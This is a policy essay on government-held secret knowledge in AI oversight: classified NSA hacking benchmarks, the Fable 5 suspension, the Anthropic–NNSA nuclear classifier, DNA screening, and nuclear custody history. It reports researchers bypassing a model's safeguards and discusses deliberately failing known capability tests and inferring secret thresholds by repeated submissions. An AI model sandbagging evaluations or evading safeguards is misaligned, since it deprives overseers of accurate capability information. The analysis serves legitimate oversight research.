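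Biology has a similar problem. Cloud and colleagues point out that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A model trained without texts about weapons may therefore still learn enough to work out the rest, while leaving out too much biology makes it useless to biologists. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing biology also made the model somewhat worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

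Narrow facts may be easier to separate. The invented biographies were easy to lock away because no other task depended on them. Real equivalents might include the exact settings for a production process or the results of an unpublished weapons test. A government may be the only one holding such facts, including some of the hazard data that filters need, and could keep them in a separate module. But real facts, unlike an invented person's salary, are connected to the rest of science, so a sufficiently capable model might still work some of them out.

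## Secret government tests and control over release

A government can leave the model with the firm and keep only the test that decides whether the model is dangerous. The United States set up such an arrangement in June 2026. Firms hold the weights and run the service. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, keeps a classified benchmark, a capability test whose contents or thresholds are state secrets. A firm can do business for months without seeing the benchmark, but the secrecy becomes a problem when the government calls the firm's model dangerous and its engineers want to know why.

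### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, led the group.

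Under the order, a covered frontier model is one that the NSA's director determines crosses the threshold, after consulting several other officials. The order gives no other definition, such as an amount of computing power or a list of specific skills. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against insider leaks. They can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

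The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, not at the public launch, which may come much later. If only the partners have the model for the next month, the public could wait two months from the day the government first gets access. An earlier draft reportedly allowed the government 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

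By its own terms, this section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval process for new models, so a firm can decline to take part. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If a firm takes part and the government keeps its model for too long or favours a rival, the firm would need to sue under some other law.

Firms can't decline the designation itself. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about the rule, but its practical effect is limited. The NSA can test a released model as any customer could, with the filters on, but it would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. The order also attaches no duties to the designation, which hurts a firm mainly if the government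 uses it to justify pressure by other means.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that a secret threshold lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public or consulting anyone. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency usually has to publish a draft and consider comments, and a court can review the result.

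### CAISI and the NSA

The government already had a testing unit when Trump signed the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since then. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships.

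According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements cover testing before and after release, allow testing in classified environments, and permit experts from other agencies to take part.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who asks the ordinary version to write an attack program may get a refusal, which is little evidence of whether the model could have written it. Testing a version without safeguards also gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights after training the refusals away.

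NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the June order gave the leading role to other agencies. It provides for consultation with the Commerce Department through NIST, but does not mention CAISI. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report in May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models.

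A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo relays the report and adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the unit publish as much as possible. He welcomed the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help other researchers and developers. He also mentioned CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

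Any pause in CAISI's publications was incomplete or brief. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites a CAISI finding from July that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as capable as an American model released roughly six months earlier. That finding exposed no American firm's secrets, so its publication doesn't show whether CAISI was free to publish results on American models.

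### What kind of access the government has

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or getting access for security testing of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which companies were involved, or whether any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model.

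| Kind of access | What testers can do | Who could see the test questions | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's interface | Send requests, with or without filters | The firm | Outside testers of GPT-5 had this in 2025 |
| A copy hosted in a secure environment | The same, and keep the questions away from the firm's ordinary staff | Whoever runs the host | The CAISI agreements allow classified testing but don't describe the set-up |
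| The weights | Fine-tune the model and study its internal workings | The government alone, if it runs the machines | No public record of this for CAISI's tests or the June framework |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists CAISI, its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and Microsoft among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. At most, they could use the model through an interface with the safety filters off, including a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. The entry doesn't establish which tester had which version, and practice may have changed in 2026.

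A classified test is awkward to run through a firm's interface because the questions would pass through the firm's computers. To keep the questions secret, the government needs a copy of the model in a secure environment, which a cloud company with cleared staff could host. The firm would still have its own copy. Los Alamos has a copy of OpenAI's o3, which shows that such a transfer is practical, but the laboratory uses its copy for research.

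### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's strongest intervention in a release was the order that took Fable 5 offline. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued it on 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, before the framework was due and under a different law. The order also covered Mythos 5 and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

An unpublished letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before making either model available to any foreign person. According to National Law Review, the letter reportedly invoked the Export Control Reform Act and rules on exports for military intelligence. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone that evening.

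The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Officials feared attackers could do the same, but did not publicly disclose a specific threat. An unnamed White House official told Politico the government had turned to export controls only after pleading for hours with Anthropic to cooperate.

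Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things and that defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The security expert Alex Stamos told Tech Policy Press that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but far from unbeatable, and that the available tests of such skills were "not fantastic". The NSA may have better tests, but outsiders can't judge them.

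The government restored access in stages. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the weakness in the safeguards had been addressed. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

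In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council complains that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company has no clear guidance. It also considers export controls a poor tool because they normally restrict particular uses, such as weapons development, but here they took a whole service offline.

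The dispute also affected the NSA, parts of which temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One. The New York Times reports that the agency was using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An order from one department thus interrupted a security agency's work because the agency depended on a system that the company controlled. A copy on the NSA's own machines could have kept running if the agency's lawyers had allowed it. Another June directive required defence and intelligence agencies to buy AI from several suppliers, which would also have reduced the disruption.

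### The dispute over informal licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline, but the government requested a limited launch instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July, the administration gave the company "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

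The administration's opponents call this licensing in practice, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, described it in much the same way on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. When Trump signed the order, the essay's author had predicted that the voluntary programme would become an involuntary approval system.

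As far as is publicly known, OpenAI could legally have ignored the request, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's main product. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying, which seems the most plausible reading. In one respect the firms are worse off than under a formal licence, which would normally come with published conditions and a way to challenge a refusal.

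Accounts also differ on who chooses the organisations that get early access. CNBC's two unnamed sources said the White House does, while the White House says participation is voluntary.

Lutnick's letter confined Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, so the government did have a say in who could use it. OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials approved the list or merely received it. Under the June order, developers and officials are expected to choose partners together, but the order gives no criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST publish criteria based on the functions a partner performs. A hospital or bank that was turned down could then at least see which requirement it had failed.

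### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and had no plans to publish the details.

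Officials told major developers in August that the programme would not cover open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that they did so on the same day that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, called for the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds alone, since a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall published weights. It makes more sense if officials believe open-weight models are still well below the threshold. Politico's sources said the vetting would focus on the top American products.

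CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was also still secret on 13 October, when Conner listed open questions, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops firms from sharing models with foreign governments.

The question about foreign governments may already matter in practice. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested Mythos 5. The change could be due to an American rule or to Anthropic's own decision to pause some outside cyber tests after a security failure.

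### Reasons for secrecy

A test of hacking ability may use real software flaws that nobody has repaired yet. If the government published the test, attackers could use those flaws, and foreign states could learn which of their systems the NSA knows how to enter. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that knowing early what new models can do is strategically valuable, so any government would want to keep that knowledge private. The column expresses little concern about the secrecy, partly on the grounds that the government probably doesn't have much of a safety test to hide yet.

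A developer that knew the test's tasks could also train its model to fail them while leaving its hacking skills otherwise intact, and the test would then miss the danger. A firm might do this because a high score brings government attention. With most benchmarks, the worry is instead that a firm will teach its model the answers to get a higher score.

These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, and compares the threshold with those in older export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key length or chip performance that triggered a rule, but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests a similar approach for AI, with a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, followed by a secret test.

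A public capability threshold would be vaguer than the old rules on key length. Any engineer can count the bits in a key, but a model's measured hacking ability depends on the tasks, the tools that testers provide and the time they allow. Still, developers would learn a good deal from a statement such as "the model can take over a typical company network without human help", and attackers would learn very little.

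### What the developer can't find out

A firm that learns its model is covered can't repeat the test, so it doesn't know how much the result owed to luck. Suppose the test has 100 independent tasks and a threshold of 50 successes. A model that solves 47% of such tasks on average will reach the threshold in about 31% of attempts. A firm that could see the score and rerun the test would soon notice that its model was borderline.

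The firm also can't easily find the cause. The model may have learned to attack software because the firm trained it to repair software, or the NSA's testers may have given it unusually good tools. Engineers would want to read the records of the successful attacks to tell these explanations apart. Without those records, they may remove useful skills and leave the dangerous one in place.

Planning is also harder, because a firm that doesn't know whether its next model will be covered can't be sure when its partners will get it. Firms can ask about a model under development, which helps, but the answer may change as training continues or if the government moves the threshold. A reassuring answer could also be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA sets and applies the standard itself, and that no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes.

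### Possible remedies

The government could show the details to a developer's employees who have security clearances. The June order already allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so this needs no new law. It is probably the best way to find the cause of a bad result, because a cleared engineer could read the records of the test. But she might then have to ask colleagues to change the model's training without telling them why. Many researchers at AI companies are foreign citizens, who generally can't get an American clearance. The government could also withdraw an engineer's clearance during a dispute.

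Public sample tests would help far more people. The NSA or CAISI could publish tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the secret ones, built on flaws that software makers have already repaired. Developers could then follow a model's progress during training and estimate whether it was near the threshold. The agencies would have to check regularly that scores on the samples still predicted scores on the secret test, and replace the samples once models had learned the answers. The samples wouldn't explain a surprising result on the secret test.

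The government might report only whether a model scored well below, near or well above the threshold for each type of task. This would identify borderline cases and reveal little about the questions, but a firm that could submit many versions of a model might work out the threshold. If there were 100 possible levels, the firm could find the threshold with seven pass-or-fail answers by halving the range each time, provided it could measure and adjust its models precisely enough. Limiting submissions would make this harder.

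An appeal would require somebody other than the NSA to see the test. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Under the proposal they would assess models before the decision, but they could also rerun a disputed test.

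The centres would be less independent of the government. They work mainly under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to contradict the agency. A panel that included CAISI experts or judges with security clearances would be more convincing.

Any appeal would also have to be fast. Fable was offline for 19 days and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, so a panel that took two months would have ruled after both had ended. A second test within a few days would help a firm in that position more than a full hearing later.

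## Filters built from knowledge that developers may not hold

A secret test is run once, before a model is released, but a filter has to check every conversation afterwards. The filter usually runs on the firm's own machines, so some of the government's knowledge has to reach the firm. This is hardest with nuclear weapons, because under American law a model's answer can be secret even if no official has ever seen it.

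### The born-secret rule

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes "restricted data", which includes information on designing nuclear weapons, secret from the moment it exists, even if an undergraduate works it out alone. Other information usually becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Anyone who communicates or receives restricted data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that somebody will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

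The best-known case dates from 1979, when the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public information to explain the hydrogen bomb in an article for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government admitted that the science was public but argued that the article contained "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on its argument.

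A language model can combine public sources into something nobody has published, as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that gives instructions for a bomb may well be communicating restricted data. If a developer publishes the weights and people can extract the information from them, the weights might be restricted too. No court has decided either point.

The rule can even cover a developer's own test results. An engineer might test an unreleased model by asking it about weapon design. Its answer may be wrong, correct but already public, or correct and secret, and she can't tell which without access to the secrets. If it is secret, her test log now contains restricted data, and she may break the law by sending it to a colleague or printing it in a safety report. The answer sheet she needs to mark the test would also be secret. Even the marks can reveal a secret, for example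 if the model suggests ten values for a quantity and an official ticks the correct one.

An engineer who tests for safety and guards the results has a reasonable defence, since she doesn't intend harm. But Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case largely assumed the publisher had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could do damage. A prosecutor might also quote a company's own public warnings about nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing procedure, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller developers.

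### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

Anthropic let the government test Claude for nuclear risks. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which owns the Los Alamos laboratory, had been trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a top-secret environment since April 2024. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

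After a year of this, the two sides began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Each had something it could not share. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, which announced the result in August 2025, describes how they worked around this:

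1. The NNSA used what it had learned from the tests to write a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from examples that the NNSA supplied.
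4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether each label was right.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

The NNSA didn't have to share the knowledge behind the indicators, and no user's conversation went to a weapons agency. This separation meant that neither side could check the whole system. Anthropic's engineers could see the list but not what the NNSA had left off it, either because it was too secret or because nobody had thought of it. The NNSA, which could correct the labels on artificial prompts, couldn't see how real users phrase their questions.

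### The published figures

In Anthropic's preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which press reports such as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) round to 96%.

These numbers are consistent only if most of the test prompts were harmful. If every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, then 5.2% of the harmful share must equal the 3.8% of labels that were wrong, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In real traffic, harmful nuclear questions are extremely rare, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right nearly 100% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless as a measure of performance in use.

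The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because the test included few harmless prompts. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, the test used more than 300 prompts. If it used 300, only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 81. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms.

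The test may also have been too easy. The indicators and the sample prompts both came from the NNSA, so the test may mostly have measured whether the classifier had learned the NNSA's list. Harmful prompts that approach the subject in ways the list doesn't cover might get through much more often than the 5.2% recorded in the test. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds and doesn't state whether the published figures come from prompts that weren't used in that process.

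### What happened in use

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier as an experiment on an unstated percentage of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the classifier soon flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

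The classifier also correctly flagged deliberately suspicious prompts from some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This is good evidence that the system was connected and working, but weaker evidence that it would catch real attackers, who would try to look harmless.

Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic but gave no rates for that traffic. Misses would be hard to count, because nobody reviews the millions of conversations that the classifier passes. Newer figures do not appear to be public. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a safety report that accompanies the model) still had a section on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists evaluations of chemical and biological risks but has no nuclear section. The classifier could still be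 running, since the sections on weapons risks mainly cover what the models can do.

By then, the partnership was caught in a political dispute. On 27 February, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

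It isn't clear whether the order applied to the classifier, because the NNSA was helping Anthropic rather than using its product. If the NNSA had withdrawn, the classifier would have kept running with the old indicators, and customers would have noticed nothing. But Anthropic would have had nobody to ask whether those indicators were still adequate for a new model, or whether a strange answer was dangerous.

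### A thousand false alarms

Even a good filter needs expert reviewers. Suppose one query in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million queries, it would catch 9 or 10 of the 10 harmful ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to look through more than 100 alarms to find each real case.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million queries | Harmful queries caught | Alarms to check for each real case |
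|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | About 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 or 10 | About 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 or 10 | About 2 |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch only one more harmful query for every two million queries. The amount of work depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

That rate could be much lower across all of Claude's traffic than in conversations about nuclear subjects, because a question about a recipe or taxes is unlikely to trigger a nuclear filter. If one query in 1,000 were about a nuclear subject, and the filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of the harmless nuclear queries, a million queries would produce about 36 false alarms.

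A second filter can also help. If it removed 95% of the 1,000 false alarms in the main example and kept 90% of the real cases, reviewers would be left with about 50 false alarms and 8 or 9 real cases. Anthropic's summaries act as this kind of filter and require no secret knowledge, because the rest of a conversation is often enough to show that someone is discussing the news.

The technical conversations that remain are difficult to judge. A user might be a reactor engineer or might be building a weapon, and the one detail that reveals which could mean nothing to an untrained reader. Anthropic's reviewer, who has the conversation, doesn't know which details matter, and the NNSA expert who does know doesn't have access to it.

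Anthropic could send every flagged conversation to the NNSA. In the main example, more than 99% of them would come from innocent people, whose private questions would go to a nuclear weapons agency. Anthropic could remove the names, or write an artificial version of each conversation as it did for the test, but a reviewer who doesn't know which details matter might change one that does. The government could instead give security clearances to a few Anthropic employees to review the flagged conversations in a secure room, as with the secret hacking test. This is probably the best option for a small number of cases.

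The government could also build the secret knowledge into a second classifier and run it on a sealed machine. Anthropic would submit only the material flagged by the first classifier, and the machine would return a yes or a no. Anthropic would need to trust that no one could read its submissions, and the NNSA would have to limit the number of queries so that Anthropic could not work out the secret rules by trial and error.

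### Screening DNA without seeing the list

SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss non-profit foundation, does something similar for companies that make DNA to order. These companies compare orders with lists of hazardous sequences because a customer could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. But a complete list would help an attacker, especially if it included little-known hazards, and customers don't want outsiders to read their orders.

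SecureDNA protects both secrets with cryptography. The manufacturer's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. A public formula turns each piece x into a number H(x), and the system holds a secret key k. The check then works as follows, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result:

1. The manufacturer's software picks a random number r and sends H(x)ʳ to several key servers. The random number disguises the piece, so the servers can't tell what it is.
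2. Each server applies its share of the key. The software combines their replies to get H(x)ʳᵏ.
3. The software removes r, leaving H(x)ᵏ. This is a fingerprint of the piece, and nobody can make one without the servers' help.
4. The software sends the fingerprint to a database that contains fingerprints of the hazardous pieces, made with the same key. The database reports whether there is a match.

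The manufacturer never sees the list, and the designers split the key among the key servers by Shamir's method, so no single server holds all of it. Someone who already has a suspicious sequence can still learn whether it is on the list by submitting it, so the servers have to limit how much each customer or manufacturer can check.

This works well because DNA is written in four letters and the computer only has to check whether two pieces are identical. There are about 10¹⁸ possible 30-letter pieces, so a random piece would almost never match one on the list by chance. But harmless organisms share some sequences with dangerous ones, so the list has to leave those sequences out. An attacker can change a few letters, but the list can include likely variants.

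A question about weapons can be worded in countless ways, so a list of fingerprints would miss almost all versions of it. The same words can also be innocent or dangerous depending on the conversation. Running a frontier model on encrypted data is too slow, but the method might be practical for a small classifier that only checks flagged content.

A refusal also causes fewer problems in DNA screening. The manufacturer can hold the order and ask the customer what it is for, and SecureDNA lets laboratories with permission to work on a listed hazard attach a certificate to their order. For a well-known virus, the system can name the match without revealing anything new. If the entry is secret, neither the manufacturer nor the customer could tell whether the match was a mistake, so they would need to appeal to someone who can see the list.

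### Britain's authorised testers

A developer may also be unable to test its model because the output is illegal. In Britain, making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime, with no general exception for safety testing. A developer who tested whether an image model could produce such material would therefore risk prosecution if it did. DIGIT, a technology news site, explained that this meant the authorities could remove images only after somebody had made them.

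In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. Ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them taken down (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The foundation's reports of AI-generated material had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as the Home Office minister, Hanson, explained in a letter to another member of the House of Lords (*Crime and Policing Bill*, 2025). He presented the proposal to the Lords later that month (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

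The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the Act takes effect. Ministers often bring parts of a large British Act into force later, and the testing defence covers only people they have authorised. No list of authorised testers appears to be public, so testing under the new law may not have begun.

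The Act also makes it a crime to have AI models optimised for producing this material, as outlined in the UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The testing defence instead addresses ordinary models that can produce it by accident or through misuse.

Legal permission solves most of the British problem, because a trained tester can recognise an illegal image without access to state secrets. If ministers authorise the developer, its staff can examine the failure and repair the model. If they authorise only a charity, the charity can tell the developer what failed and which prompts caused it, but handing over the images would raise the same legal difficulty.

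A similar defence for nuclear testing would remove some of the legal risk that Zhang and Henderson describe. But an engineer who was allowed to keep the model's answers still could not tell which were correct, so she would also need a security clearance or a cleared colleague.

### When a yes or no is enough

A yes or no from the filter is enough when the firm can act on it without knowing the reason. A DNA manufacturer can refuse an order without changing its machines, and an AI firm can block an answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Mistakes are tolerable if they are rare, the customer can wait, and someone with access to the secret can correct them quickly.

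A yes or no from the filter is not enough when the firm has to change something. If a filter's alarms triple overnight, the cause could be a war in the news, a fault in an update or an organised attempt to get weapons advice, and each requires a different response. Anthropic could sort out the alarms about the Middle East because it had the conversations and needed only ordinary knowledge to understand them. If the alarms had concerned an obscure technical term, engineers with only a yes or no would have been guessing whether to switch the filter off or accept the false alarms.

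Developers need even more explanation to retrain a model. As with the secret hacking test, a developer told only of a failure wouldn't know whether to remove some training data, strengthen the refusals, or leave the model alone and improve the filter.

The NNSA's indicators are a useful compromise because they explain more than a yes or no but reveal less than the classified knowledge. They work best for faults that the NNSA foresaw when it wrote them. For other faults, the developer has to be able to reach someone with the classified knowledge, preferably within hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a meeting whose participants found that AI developers and nuclear specialists often don't understand each other's work well enough to foresee problems. The paper suggests regular contact and incident reporting between developers,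 government and the national laboratories. It is mainly about AI in nuclear command systems, but a firm running a nuclear filter needs the same contacts, and needs them to continue during any dispute with the government.

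## How civilian custody of American nuclear weapons ended

From 1947, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held America's atomic bombs, while the armed forces had the aircraft to drop them. The arrangement lasted in some form for 20 years. It is the fullest historical case of one body keeping something that another had to be ready to use at short notice.

The main account is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The Defense Department was a party to the dispute, so its account should be treated with some caution. Censors have also blacked out many of the numbers.

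### The dispute of 1948

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 after a fight over who should control the bomb. The scientists who had built the bomb opposed a rival bill that would have kept nuclear work under the Army. According to the Arms Control Association, General Leslie Groves, their wartime chief, helped their case by refusing to give Congress classified information. The law that passed made the commission's five civilian members responsible for making and storing the weapons, but the president could order them to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

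At first the commission had little to deliver. In April 1947, its chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Truman that the country had about 13 bombs. None was assembled, and no team was ready to assemble one. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that an attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks to launch.

The generals still wanted custody of the bombs, and General Kenneth Nichols made their case in the spring of 1948. He argued that in an emergency the weapons had to be available at once and under a single command, and that planners needed to know each weapon's location and condition. He also argued that the men who would use a bomb in battle couldn't rely on it unless they had handled, assembled and repaired it. He warned in his memorandum that when two masters control one function, "there is room for failure to act on an essential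 matter". He expected the failure to come from confusion rather than bad faith.

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. His specialists also found ways to improve the weapons when they inspected them, which he didn't think the military could do. Lilienthal added that the armed forces had no experience of storing or maintaining the bombs, so they couldn't rely on them. This argument was partly circular, since the armed forces could hardly gain that experience while the commission kept the bombs. Wellerstein notes that soldiers needed a full FBI investigation even to look at a bomb casing.

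Lilienthal also had nontechnical reasons. According to Wellerstein, Lilienthal's journals show that he thought the military was far too eager to use the bomb and that he wanted his new agency to defend its territory.

The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany, but their atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked for custody of the stockpile, and Truman refused. Truman said publicly that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In a letter that Forrestal received in August, Truman cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system, and the world situation. According to Forrestal, Truman had also said he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

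### Bombs with a removable core

Shared custody was possible because the early bombs could be separated into parts. A nuclear explosion needs a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which ordinary explosives squeeze until a chain reaction starts. In many early designs, the core was a separate capsule that the crew inserted shortly before use. In some later ones, a mechanism could insert it during the flight. Without the capsule, the bomb could produce only a conventional explosion.

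The military could therefore store the large, heavy part near its aircraft while the commission kept the capsules. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked to put non-nuclear parts in Britain. Truman agreed, and soon sent more to Guam and to an aircraft carrier. If he decided to use the bombs, fast transport planes would bring the capsules from the United States. Having the other parts in place cut the time needed for a first strike and freed aircraft for other work, but the military still couldn't launch a nuclear attack without the commission's capsules.

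By then, the commission depended on the military for much of the work of custody. At one storage site, known as Baker, 11 commission staff supervised about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. The official history concludes that nobody could still doubt the military's technical competence, which answered Bradbury's first objection.

### The transfers

In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman decided to give the military a small number of nuclear capsules. Gordon Dean, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, heard about the military's request indirectly and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time they met. The weapons reached Guam in late June.

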